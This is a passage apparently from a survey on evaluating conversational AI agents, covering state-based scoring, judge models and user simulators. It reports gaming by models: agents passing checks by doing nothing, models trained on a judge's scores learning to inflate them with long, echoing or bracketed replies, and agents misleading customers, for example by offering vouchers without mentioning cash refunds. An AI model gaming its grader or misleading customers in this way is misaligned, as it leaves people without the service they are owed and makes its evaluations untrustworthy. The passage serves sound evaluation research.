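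Correcting an answer key can create a new task that an agent can pass by doing nothing. In the $150 certificate task, the corrected solution is to look up the passenger's details and change nothing, so an empty reply would again pass if only the state were checked. Other corrections have the opposite effect. For three of the airline tasks, the old key required no action, but the new one requires a cancellation, a change of flights or a new booking.

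τ²-Bench already has a way to demand evidence of a refusal. Besides comparing states, a task can require particular actions to appear in the log, such as looking up a reservation. This would stop the empty reply, although an agent could still look up the right record and then refuse for the wrong reason.

Princeton HAL instead deleted the doubtful airline tasks, which left 26 of the original 50. The best agent on its list scores 83.1% on these. Each task is worth almost 4 points, so small differences between agents mean little.

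*J-tau* (2026), a Japanese benchmark modelled on τ-bench, reports that the revised English version still has tasks that are unsolvable or have no single correct ending. It also says that τ-bench's method of combining scores overestimates some models.

### A market with hundreds of agents

State-based scoring can also measure how well a whole market works. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025) simulates a market in which customers' AI agents buy meals or building work from businesses' agents. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer's agent knows what its customer wants but not which business offers it or at what price. The businesses' agents know their own services and prices but not the customers' budgets or preferences.

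Agents can search, send messages, make order proposals and pay. Each payment names the proposal it accepts, so the environment knows exactly who bought what. For a customer *i* and a transaction *j*, the gain is

*U* = *V* × *F* − *P*,

where *V* is what the customer's need is worth in dollars, *P* is the price, and *F* is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer asked for and 0 otherwise. The researchers set *V* at twice the average price of the requested items.

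Suppose a customer wants a plate of flautas at a restaurant with live music, and flautas cost $11 on average. Getting both is worth $22 to her. If her agent orders flautas for $10 at a place with live music, she gains $12. If it orders them for $9 at a place without music, she loses $9. If it buys nothing, she gains nothing, so an idle agent gets no credit in this market.

Total consumer welfare is the sum of these gains over all transactions. Because the environment stores every menu, price and customer request, code can find the cheapest suitable business for each customer and calculate the highest possible total. Bansal and colleagues compare the agents' total with this maximum and with the results of simpler rules, such as always buying from the cheapest business that has the right items.

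When the agents had to search for businesses themselves, most of the commercial models beat the cheapest-price rule because they could ask about things like live music. When the environment gave them the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the optimum. The models could therefore question businesses and choose well among a few good candidates, and much of the remaining loss came from the search for those candidates.

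When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, total welfare fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, and all these models date from 2025 or earlier. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many the search returned.

The log of proposals suggests one reason is that the agents tended to accept the first offer they received. This tendency was so strong that replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality. The welfare total alone would have shown that customers were losing money, but not that slower businesses were losing sales they deserved.

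The precision of these totals depends on the designers' assumptions. A real customer might enjoy her flautas without live music, but the formula assigns that meal no value. If an agent bought the same suitable meal twice, the formula as written would count its full value both times. A designer who copies this method should count each need only once.

### What the record leaves out

Two agents can both return the water bottle correctly, one politely and the other after insulting the customer. Both leave the database in the same state, and both can include the required amounts in their messages. τ³-Bench scores its banking tasks this way so that a polished conversation can't make up for a missing refund. That is a good rule for deciding whether the agent did the job, but it doesn't measure rudeness that may put the customer off dealing with the agent again.

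Omissions in a score matter more when developers use it for training. In *MUA-RL*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models on τ-bench's tasks with a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. They removed the check for required strings because they found it interfered with learning to use the tools. As a result, a model that ignores a customer's question about how many shirts are in stock gets the same reward as one that answers it, as long as the final database is correct.

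State-based scoring can catch some false statements, but only if the designers plan for it. An airline agent might tell a passenger that her refund will arrive tomorrow when refunds take a week. If the agent must enter the date through a tool, code can compare it with the airline's rules. But a true statement can still mislead. If the agent says "I can offer you a voucher" and never mentions that she is entitled to cash, she may accept the voucher, and the database will contain a valid transaction that she agreed to.

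Trust is harder to record because it concerns what the customer will do next time. An episode ends before then, and most simulated customers don't remember earlier episodes. To measure trust from the state, a test would need customers who remember how the agent treated them and can take their business elsewhere.

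## When is a judge's opinion needed, and how far can it be trusted?

Judging whether an agent was rude to a customer requires reading the conversation. Human readers are slow and expensive, so researchers often use a judge model instead.

### What code can't grade

Success at many social goals leaves no record that code can check. In the SOTOPIA task about a partner who keeps texting during a video call, success means the partner stops and doesn't resent being asked. A designer could put a phone in the simulator and have code check whether the partner puts it down, but an agent could pass that check by threatening to break up.

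Secrets cause a similar problem. If a car seller's lowest price is $3,400, code can search the agent's messages for that number. But the search will find nothing if the agent offers to go "a little under three and a half thousand", even though the buyer can now closely estimate the lowest price.

Fixed checks can also fail good work. Purwar and Choudhary (2026), in *MM-tau-p²*, ran τ²-Bench's telecom and retail tasks by text and by voice. They criticize a check that compares the agent's tool calls with an expected list. An agent that enters 2+1 in the calculator fails if the list has 1+2. In another task, the simulated customer was meant to ask about exchanging two products and drop one at the last minute. She dropped it early, so the agent never looked it up and failed the check. Purwar and Choudhary propose giving a judge model both the expected and the actual calls and having it decide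 which ones the conversation needed.

Comparing final database states may be a better remedy here than using a judge. Neither a sum nor a lookup changes the database, so this comparison would not have penalised either agent. Purwar and Choudhary left it out because they considered it redundant.

### Seven grades for one conversation

SOTOPIA, from 2023, was an early attempt to grade what code can't. Two players, each a model or a person, act out characters with private goals for up to 20 turns. GPT-4 then grades each character on seven scales and gives a reason for each grade. Zhou and colleagues had several people grade 200 of the episodes with the same instructions. The last two columns show the correlation between GPT-4's grades and theirs, where 1 is perfect and 0 is none.

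| Scale | Range | What it measures | Model played the character | Person played the character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | How far the character achieved its goal | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | What the character gained or lost | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Whether the relationship improved or suffered | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | Whether the behaviour was natural and in character | 0.45 | 0.27 |
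| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | Whether the character learned something new and important | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Whether the character broke norms or laws | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Secret | −10 to 0 | Whether the character gave away a secret | 0.22 | – |

The last two scales stop at zero because Zhou and colleagues treat keeping secrets and following rules as a minimum.

GPT-4 was a usable judge of whether a character got what it wanted. It was much worse at judging knowledge and secrets, the scales closest to private information, which cover what an agent finds out and what it gives away. It also often graded secrets and broken rules more generously than people did. The correlation for secrets is uncertain because it depends on a handful of leaks. The models' average grades on that scale were between −0.07 and −0.14, so most episodes must have scored zero.

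The human grades are not a perfect standard either, because the graders agreed with each other only moderately (a kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is full agreement).

In many episodes, GPT-4 graded conversations in which it had also played a character. It does not seem to have simply favoured itself, since on the 20 hardest tasks it gave people about 6 out of 10 for goal completion and its own play 4.85.

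### What happens when a model trains on the grades

A judge's grades for conversations can also be used to train a model. *SOTOPIA-π* (2024), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, tried this with Mistral-7B, a small open model. The model learned first from conversations between copies of GPT-4, then from its own. In both cases, the researchers selected the conversations by GPT-4's grade for goal completion. GPT-4 and human graders then each scored 28 conversations per model on hard tasks.

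| Model | GPT-4's grade | Human grade | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B before training | 3.25 | 2.89 | 0.36 |
| Trained on its own best conversations | 3.96 | 3.32 | 0.64 |
| Trained on GPT-4's conversations | 4.82 | 3.55 | 1.27 |
| Trained on both | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.42 |
| GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.64 |

The full training closed 93% of the gap between Mistral-7B and GPT-4 according to GPT-4's grades, but 59% according to human grades. The model probably improved, but by less than GPT-4's grades indicate. The human figures are rough, and even the improvement over the untrained model falls just short of the usual significance threshold (p = 0.059).

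GPT-4 may give higher grades to its own style, which the trained model had copied. But it overrated its own conversations by less than half as much as the trained model's, so this can't be the full explanation. Selecting training conversations by grade probably contributed too. A grade reflects the quality of the conversation plus the judge's error, so picking the highest-graded conversations also picks ones that the judge overrated. The model then learns whatever made the judge overrate them.

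*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) reports a more extreme case. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model to predict the next reply in everyday conversations. The judge, a copy of the same small model, compared each prediction with the real reply for meaning and completeness. The researchers dropped two other criteria, intention and style, because even Claude Opus 4.5 matched human grades poorly on them. On the two they kept, Claude's grades correlated with people's at above 0.5, and the small judge's grades correlated with Claude's about as well.

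During training, the judge's score rose steadily, reaching about 1.8 out of 2 for a version that reasoned before replying. But when people compared the models' replies with the real ones, without knowing which was which, the models trained on the judge's scores never won, while the original model had won 36.5% of the time. The trained models had learned to write very long replies, repeat what the other speaker had just said and ask needless questions. Some put several alternative replies in brackets, presumably so that one would match. When the researchers filtered out the simpler tricks and added a reward based on length, new tricks appeared. Training on the real replies without a judge raised the win rate to between 47% and 50%, so the task itself was learnable.

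The judge had done reasonably well when it was checked on ordinary replies, but training produced replies unlike any in that check. Gandhi and colleagues found that the tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which was too expensive to use in training. A stronger judge may well be harder to fool, but none of these models had trained against Claude, so the result doesn't show that Claude would still be harder to fool if one did.

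Researchers still use SOTOPIA both as a test and as a source of training tasks. *SocialRL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) grades each message as well as the final outcome. After each message, a reward model writes two to four yes-or-no criteria for each of six qualities, such as progress towards the goal and care for the relationship. The score for a quality is the share of its criteria that the message meets. The weights on the qualities change during the conversation, favouring rapport early and the goal in the middle.

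Yes-or-no criteria are easier to inspect than a mark out of ten. But the reward model writes them after reading the message, so it may choose criteria that the message already meets. Wang and colleagues report that goal achievement rose by an average of 9.2 percentage points across four benchmarks. A judge model also produced that figure, and in *SOTOPIA-π* judge-model scores rose faster than human grades.

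### How often judges agree with people

A judge can have a high overall agreement rate with a human and still be less reliable on one type of decision. *ATOD* (Zhang, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) used a judge on synthetic conversations in which an assistant handles several requests at once, such as a flight and a dinner that depends on the arrival time. One of the researchers checked 2,880 of the judge's decisions, from 100 conversations, and agreed with 94.0% of them. Nearly two thirds of those decisions were about whether a request had changed status, for example from open to completed. Agreement was lower, at 81.6%, on whether an unprompted suggestion had helped, but only 190 decisions were of this type, so they hardly affected the overall rate.

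Even 81.6% agreement is less impressive than it sounds. The judge found roughly 60% of such suggestions both justified and helpful, so a judge that always said yes would probably have agreed with the researcher more than half the time. Only one person did the checking, so the audit couldn't measure how often two people would agree with each other.

*Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2026) measured how often judge models agree with people. The study collected 200 voice calls in which a person booked a flight for two or rescheduled one passenger, speaking to a human agent or one of four AI systems. Several people compared pairs of calls about the same task and chose the one the agent had handled better. An individual's choice matched the others' 84.2% of the time. The best judge model matched the majority 64.7% of the time, no better than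 always picking the shorter call (65.0%). Another judge model matched it only 38.4% of the time, worse than tossing a coin. A booking system could have recorded more easily whether the agent made the right change.

The judges did little better on small talk. Züfle and colleagues also used 1,636 recorded conversations between strangers, who rated the conversations afterwards. The highest correlation between a judge's grades and those ratings was 0.32. When asked to compare two conversations, two of the judges picked whichever came first about 90% of the time. Showing each pair in both orders exposes this bias. All the judges were open models with at most 30 billion parameters, so frontier models may do better.

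Judges also use different parts of the scale, so a 7 from one may mean the same as a 5 from another. Züfle and colleagues recommend running each new judge on 32 conversations with known human ratings and converting its grades so that their average and spread match the human ones:

converted grade = *m*ₕ + *s*ₕ × (*g* − *m*ⱼ) / *s*ⱼ,

where *g* is the judge's grade, *m*ⱼ and *s*ⱼ are the average and standard deviation of its grades on the 32 conversations, and *m*ₕ and *s*ₕ are the human equivalents. The human ratings there average 0.785 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.094. If a judge averages 6 out of 10 with a standard deviation of 2, its grade of 8 becomes 0.879. The conversion makes different judges comparable, but it never changes the order in which a judge ranks conversations, so a poor judge stays poor.

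Larger models can be inconsistent too. In some of the telecom tasks, the customer's SIM card is locked, and the agent should transfer her to a human because it can't unlock the card. Purwar and Choudhary used GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 as judges, and both passed some of these conversations while failing others that were nearly the same. Adding the rule about locked SIM cards to the judge's instructions resolved two of the contradictory cases, but three remained. GPT-5 also gave pass rates up to 17 points higher than GPT-4.1 did, partly because it accepted most transfers as justified, including some that weren't. Hard tasks lead to more transfers, so these errors mainly affect the tasks that best separate strong agents from weak ones.

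The two judges' grades differed most on whether the agent's clarifying questions were necessary, a measure central to elicitation. In one set of retail conversations, GPT-4.1 labeled 97% of the questions necessary, while GPT-5 labeled only 25% necessary. A benchmark that used such grades to reward good questions would give very different results depending on its judge.

A judge that usually agrees with people can still put two agents in the wrong order. Suppose an agent truly succeeds in a share *s* of its episodes, and the judge passes a share *t* of its successes and a share *f* of its failures. The agent's score will be

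score = *s* × *t* + (1 − *s*) × *f*.

Suppose agent X succeeds 60% of the time and agent Y 50%, and the judge passes 95% of both agents' successes. If it also passes 20% of both agents' failures, X scores 65% and Y scores 57.5%, so the gap shrinks but the order is right. If Y is better at sounding as if it has finished the job, the judge might pass 40% of Y's failures. Y then scores 67.5%, higher than X, even though 83% of the judge's verdicts across both agents are correct. Testers should therefore check agreement separately for each agent they want to compare.

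### Asking for a fact instead of a grade

Some designs use a judge model only to find out what happened, and leave the scoring to code. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem*, had pairs of speech models talk to each other for a minute at a time. The models had no tool for making binding offers, so a judge model has to work out from the transcript what they agreed.

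In one task, a hidden profile, two models have to choose a rehearsal room to book. Each model knows why two of the five rooms are unavailable, so together they can rule out all but one. The judge, Claude Opus 5, reports which room the pair settled on, and code compares that with the right answer. The judge doesn't need to know which room is right, so a persuasive case for the wrong room gets no credit.

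The method also shows how a pair failed, which a single grade for teamwork would not. About half the pairs never settled on a room. The speech model MiniCPM-o reached a decision in only 41% of its conversations, but 40% of those decisions were right, and no other model's decisions were more accurate.

In another task, one model has to keep a secret, such as the name of the holiday cottage where a guest is staying. Code searches the model's speech for the name, so it would miss a broad hint. When the task is haggling over a price, a deal counts only if the judge confirms one agreed number and that number also appears in the transcript. This stops the judge from making up a price, but it wouldn't catch a judge that reported the seller's opening price by mistake, because that number is also in the transcript. A stricter version would have the judge quote each side's acceptance and have code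 confirm that the quotes appear in the transcript.

Current models seem to be good at this kind of reading. In the supply-contract negotiations described earlier, two models that independently extracted the terms almost always agreed. But a narrow question can still have an unclear answer. Whether an agent "resolved" a locked SIM card by transferring the customer depends on what the designers mean by "resolved". It would be better to ask the judge why the agent transferred her, and use code to check whether the rules allow a transfer for that reason.

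Some questions can't be answered by checking facts. For example, Kim and colleagues still rely on a judge to grade how well a model stays in an assigned role, such as a doctor examining a patient.

### Who should grade what

A sensible rule is to use code to check anything the environment records, a judge to check facts that appear only in the conversation, and people to assess anything that depends on how someone felt. A judge's opinion can substitute for people's opinions about how someone felt, but testers should use it only after comparing the two on the same question.

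| Question | Who answers it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent book the right flight? | Code | Run an agent that does nothing |
| What price did the two sides agree on aloud? | A judge extracts it and code scores it | Require a quotation and check it |
| Did the agent hint at its lowest price? | A judge, after code has searched for the number | Have people read a sample, including conversations that the judge cleared |
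| Was the agent rude? | A judge, if it has matched people on this question | Show pairs in both orders and try a second judge |
| Would the customer come back? | The customer | Ask real customers, since simulated ones tend to give inflated ratings |

People can check a small sample of the judge's verdicts, but the sample has to cover each agent. If people check 100 of a judge's verdicts on one agent and agree with 80, the true agreement rate is probably between 72% and 88%. That range is narrow enough to reject a bad judge, but not to trust a three-point difference between two agents.

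Scores from separate graders should also stay separate. SOTOPIA's overall score is the plain average of its seven scales, so giving away a secret completely lowers an agent's score as much as failing completely at its goal. A bank would probably weigh those two failures differently, which it can't do if it sees only the average.

Using a judge's grades for training needs the most caution, because a check of the judge made beforehand stops being valid as the model changes. In *SOTOPIA-π*, the judge was 0.36 points too generous before training and 1.42 points too generous afterwards. Developers who train on a judge's grades should have people grade new conversations after every round, and stop training when the judge's grades rise but the human grades don't.

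## Who should play the other side, and do results carry over to people?

The counterpart affects every turn of a conversation, while a judge model only reads it after it ends. If a simulated customer mentions her time limit before the agent asks, the agent doesn't have to elicit it, and no scoring rule can show whether it would have.

### Five kinds of counterpart

| Counterpart | What it controls | What it distorts |
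|---|---|---|
| Fixed program | Every agent meets the same behaviour, and the tester can calculate the best reply | It reacts only in ways its designers planned |
| Copy of the agent | Both sides are equally able | Both sides share the same habits |
| Other models in a round-robin | No agent's score depends on a single partner | The average depends on which models take part |
| User simulator | The customer's goal and facts stay the same, at low cost | It may be more polite, precise or talkative than a customer |
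| People | Nothing stands in for human behaviour | They vary a lot, cost more and are usually playing a role |

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares a fixed program, language models and 216 people in one trading game. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player has private values for the other colours, between 10 cents and a dollar. If one player values a blue chip at 20 cents and another values it at 90, both gain when the second player buys it for one green chip. The program tracks the values the other players might have and rules some out each time they accept or refuse an offer. It assumes players accept any trade that benefits them.

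In the three-colour game, groups of people collected 59% of the possible gains, groups of language models up to 62%, and groups of programs up to 80%. People and models reached similar totals but behaved differently. GPT-4o made generous offers, which other copies usually accepted, while people made offers that looked fairer but were refused more often. Each kind of player played only against its own kind, so the 62% doesn't predict how a model would do against people. The programs might also do worse against people, since some people refuse profitable trades that seem unfair.

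Testing an agent against a copy of itself can make its progress look larger than it is. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) trained models on the game with books, hats and balls by having them play against themselves. Scores rose to 14 to 17 times their starting level in games between copies, but only to 2.5 to 6 times in games with people. Part of what the models learned worked only with a partner that had learned the same thing.

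A round-robin reduces this problem, but it makes a model's average depend on which opponents are included. In the price tournament described earlier, o3 took much more of the surplus from a weak buyer than from a copy of itself, so adding weak buyers would raise its average. Liang and Xu balanced the pairings in their supply-contract experiments and kept the instructions fixed so that no model gained from an easier set of opponents, but the averages still apply only to the opponents they used.

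### A score belongs to a pair

In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) kept GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 tasks from the τ-bench series and changed only the user simulator. The agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% across seven simulators, and from 58.8% to 88.6% on the retail tasks alone. A company could easily mistake a difference that large for a difference between two agents.

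The counterpart can also change which agent looks better. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of one small assistant with different simulated users, then tested each copy with several of them. The simplest simulator was a model told to play a user. A second version started from a real user's first message and improvised the rest. A third was a model trained on real users' messages. These are some of the scores from judge models, out of 100:

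| Simulator in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with the role-player | Trained with real first messages | Trained with the model of real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Model of real users | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 82.5 |

The assistant trained with the role-player narrowly beats the one trained with real first messages when the role-player acts as the test user, but loses by more than 5 points when the other simulator takes that role.

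Suh and colleagues then had 283 people use pairs of assistants for writing tasks and choose the better reply at each turn. People preferred the assistant trained with the role-player to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance, and the assistant trained with the model of real users 58.1% of the time. The researchers suggest that testing with an unfamiliar simulator can roughly substitute for testing with people. Here, the simulator test and people ranked the same assistant first, but the test also showed a 12-point gain for the role-player's assistant where people saw none. The judges in that test had also rewarded the assistants in training, which may explain part of the gain.

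*MIMESIS* (2026) also found that agents trained with a simulator based on human conversations did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user, across nine user models that neither group had encountered before. But all nine were models, so this result doesn't show how much of the benefit would carry over to people.

### When one model writes both sides

The most misleading arrangement has no separate counterpart, because one model writes both sides. *Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) compares this arrangement, which it calls script mode, with two other ways of producing the same conversations. In script mode, the model sees both characters' goals and secrets and writes the whole conversation at once. In agents mode, two models each play one character and see only that character's private information. Mindreaders mode also uses two models, but each can see the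 other's goals and secrets.

The researchers ran 450 conversations per mode with each of two models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral-8x7B, and had GPT-4 grade how well the characters achieved their goals. Characters did significantly better in script mode and mindreaders mode than in agents mode. People also found the scripted conversations more natural.

One task shows where the extra success came from. Strangers at a party each have a private list of friends and must find out whether they have a friend in common. Mindreaders did about as well as scripts, so the main obstacle for ordinary agents was the missing information. In the scripts, the shared friend's name first came up 13% of the way through the conversation on average, compared with 39% when separate agents had to look for it. The script's writer had seen both lists, so the characters could name the right friend early.

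The other task was haggling over second-hand goods. Here mindreaders did clearly worse than scripts, so knowing the other side's goal was not enough to match them. Scripted characters reached a deal 94% of the time, compared with 30% for separate agents. When one model writes both parts, neither side holds out for a better price, so, as in the bargaining tests, a high deal rate isn't evidence of skill.

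Zhou and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 on 1,252 scripted conversations and put it back in agents mode. Its deal rate rose to 93%, but it barely improved at finding mutual friends. In one example, it opened by asking whether the other person knew Chris, then tried Demetrius. It had copied the scripted characters' habit of naming somebody at once, without the knowledge that made this work. Its conversations were now as natural as the scripts, so a reader could easily have thought it had improved at the task.

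Both models are old, and current ones would probably do much better in agents mode. But the shortcut would remain, because a model that can see both lists never has to search, however capable it is. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend publishing a "simulation card" that states, among other things, who can see what. For one well-known 2023 simulation, they had to read the code to find this out.

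### The same tasks with 451 people

Separating the two sides prevents this kind of leak, but a simulated customer may still behave unlike a real one. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, tested this by having 451 people in the US play the customers in τ-bench. Three separate groups covered all 165 airline and retail tasks, for a total of 495 conversations. GPT-5.2 was the agent. The researchers then ran the same tasks with 31 language models as customers and found four kinds of difference:

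| Behaviour | People | Examples from simulators |
|---|---|---|
| Style | 29% of messages had three words or fewer, and 15.3% had a polite phrase | GPT-4o: 1% and 49% |
| Information | 2.6 details such as order numbers or email addresses per message | UserLM-8B: 4.8 |
| Clarification | 7.3% of messages expressed uncertainty | GPT-4o: 14.6%. UserLM-8B: 3% |
| Reaction to problems | 8.4% of messages changed approach, and some blamed the agent | GPT-4o: 19.1%, with less blame |

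In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the person typed only those, while GPT-4o answered in full sentences and added that it didn't remember the order number. The person took eight turns and GPT-4o took three. The measurements are fairly crude because they mostly count words and patterns, and the last row covers all messages, whether or not the agent had just made a mistake.

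To summarise the differences, the researchers built an index from 0 to 100. For each behaviour, they compared the simulator's rate *M* with the human rate *H*:

similarity = 100 × 2 min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*).

GPT-4o's similarity on politeness is 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49 + 15.3), or about 48. The index averages the scores for the four kinds of behaviour with two other measures: how closely the agent's success rates with the simulator match its success rates with people, and how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's ratings. The groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, well below GPT-4o mini at 72.1.

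A tester shouldn't choose a simulator by this index alone, because a simulator can give roughly the right success rate without sounding like a customer. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only 61.9, but when tasks were grouped by difficulty, success rates with it differed from those with people by an average of 8.6 points. With DeepSeek-V3.1, the overall winner, they differed by 11.9 points. The groups of people differed from each other by 8.1 points.

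Simulated customers also rated the agent too generously. When GPT-5.1 and the people rated the same conversations, GPT-5.1's ratings were higher by 18% of the scale for overall performance and by 55% for how human the agent seemed. But it was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

τ-bench's automatic reward, which checks the final database and required strings, had little connection with people's judgments. People considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the code failed. They considered it unsuccessful, or only partly successful, in 33% of those that the code passed. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, the association was 0.17.

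People's judgments and the code's checks measure different things and both contain errors, so people aren't necessarily right when the two disagree. A customer can't see the database, so she may leave satisfied after the agent has changed the wrong order. She may also be unhappy with a correct refusal. The agent passed the code's check in 81% of the conversations where people said that a policy had blocked their request. Some of the code's results also relied on the faulty answer keys described earlier.

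### A comparison by dialect and country

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, ran a similar comparison with fewer tasks and more kinds of people, using GPT-4o as the agent. On all 115 retail tasks, the agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5.

To compare simulated conversations with those involving people, the researchers first ran every task five times with GPT-4o on both sides. They then chose three tasks where the agent never succeeded, three where it succeeded once, and so on up to five times, so the average simulated success rate on the 18 tasks was 50%. About 220 people in the US did four tasks each, and the agent succeeded in 45.2% of their conversations.

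That error is small because larger errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it always failed in simulation, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks with a 60% success rate in simulation. Across the six difficulty levels, success rates in simulation and with people differed by an average of 15.1 percentage points.

Chance may explain part of the surprising result on the hardest tasks. An agent that succeeds at a task 20% of the time has a one-in-three chance of failing it five times in a row, so some tasks in that group were probably easier than they looked. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the moderate tasks, because 60% is close to GPT-4o's average on the whole retail set. But each difficulty level has only three tasks, so one unusual task could change that level's result a lot.

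The results also varied with the speaker:

| Group | Success with people | Average gap from the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 points |
| India, aged 18 to 34 | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya, aged 18 to 34 | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria, aged 18 to 34 | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

The difference between the two US groups remained after the researchers allowed for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty (p < 0.001). It was largest among people aged 55 and over, where the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second figure comes from only 22 people. The study can't show that dialect itself was the cause, because everyone in the first group was White and everyone in the second was Black. Differences between countries could be due to chance.

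### Do simulators make tasks easier?

Zhou and colleagues say that simulators put the agent in "easy mode". GPT-5.2 succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people, but it succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, at rates of up to 77.8%.

In the other study, customers simulated by GPT-4o also overstated the agent's success on average, by about 5 points for the US participants as a whole and about 11 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. For speakers of Standard American English, the average was almost exactly right. On the hardest tasks, the simulated customers understated the agent's success.

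The choice of simulator may explain much of the difference in size between the two studies' gaps. On the full retail set, the agent's success rate was about 8 points higher with Sonnet 4.5 as the simulator than with GPT-4o. If that also held for the 18 tasks, using Sonnet 4.5 would have widened the gap with US participants to about 13 points, close to the largest gap in the other study.

The two studies also suggest different reasons for the gap. Zhou and colleagues point to simulators that volunteer everything and stay cooperative when the agent makes mistakes. But when Jain and Sandhu's simulated users gave information too early, the agent's success rate fell by 4 points on average instead of rising. When users strayed from their goal, it fell by 52 points. People may stray more often than simulators. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators,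 and blamed the user alone for 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those with simulators. The agent may therefore do better with simulators mainly because simulators follow their instructions more closely.

If so, comparisons with paid participants could exaggerate how difficult real customers are. Unlike a participant, a real customer has no instruction sheet to misread. She may be vague or change her mind, but she knows that her own air purifier doesn't work. Neither study included customers with real problems.

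A lower success rate also doesn't prove that a simulator is realistic. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes work by Naous and colleagues in which simulators trained on real conversations lowered assistants' apparent performance. One of those simulators, UserLM-8B, lowered GPT-5.2's success rate on τ-bench to below the human level. But the simulator's index was only 62.0, and it sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. Zhou and colleagues attribute the low success rates to trouble following complicated instructions.

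### What simulators are good for

Simulators cost much less than human participants. In Jain and Sandhu's tests, Gemma-31B followed all its instructions in 84.5% of conversations and cost less than 2 cents per conversation, so using it to play the customer in all 375 tasks would cost about $7. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) paid about $10,000 for 909 conversations with people, or about $11 each. A developer can also rerun a simulation with the same goals and facts after every change to an agent, whereas a new group of people would differ from the last.

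People's results vary a lot even when nothing else changes. Dou and colleagues had 34 pairs of people work on the same maths problem with the same assistant, and in 35% of the pairs only one person reached the right answer. A few human conversations are therefore a poor way to compare two agents.

Simulators may also be better at comparing agents than at predicting success rates. Zhou and colleagues and Seshadri and colleagues each gave people only one agent, so neither study tested whether simulators rank agents correctly. Dou and colleagues compared nine assistants in maths tutoring and document writing. When the simulator had a detailed profile of each user, ratings based on its conversations correlated with human ratings at 0.77 for tutoring and 0.70 for writing, compared with 0.61 and 0.55 without the profile. The profiles came from the same human conversations that the simulator had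 to match, so the correlations may be lower for new users.

Changing the model that plays the user can change an agent's score without changing the conclusion of a comparison. In *HAS-Bench* (2026), GPT-4.1 passed between 26.7% and 40.0% of 60 tasks, depending on which of four models played the user. It passed only about 15% alone, so the user's help was valuable with all four models.

### Combining simulators and people

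A tester can run every agent with several user simulators from different companies and report each result separately. If the agents' ranking changes with the simulator, the tester can't conclude which agent is better. The report should name the exact model that played the user, its instructions, and what it could see. Without these details, another team can't tell whether a higher score comes from a better agent or an easier simulated user.

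The tester should also check what the simulated users did. In Jain and Sandhu's tests, 24.4% of the successful conversations contained a mistake by the simulated user. The agent succeeded on 94.7% of telecom tasks whether Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1 mini played the customer, but Sonnet 4.6 followed all its instructions in only 47% of conversations, compared with 74% for GPT-4.1 mini. The most common mistake was giving information too early. In successful conversations where this happened, the agent made about one fewer tool call on average, so it passed while doing less of the investigation that the task was meant to test.

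Automatic checks on simulated users can miss serious faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten faults in simulated users, such as approving broken work or favouring one agent. Three existing sets of checks each caught five or six. None caught the favouritism, although it changed the agents' ranking. The researchers' own checks caught all ten, but the researchers had also designed the faults. Even with these checks, making the simulated users quit early raised some realism scores, because the normal simulator talked for longer than real users did.

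Some conversations with people are therefore necessary. The researchers behind the 451-person study recommend comparing agents broadly with simulators, then having people do a smaller set of tasks that covers each domain and includes easy and hard cases. A tester can use that sample to correct the simulated score:

estimated success with people = *S* + (*H* − *S*ₕ),

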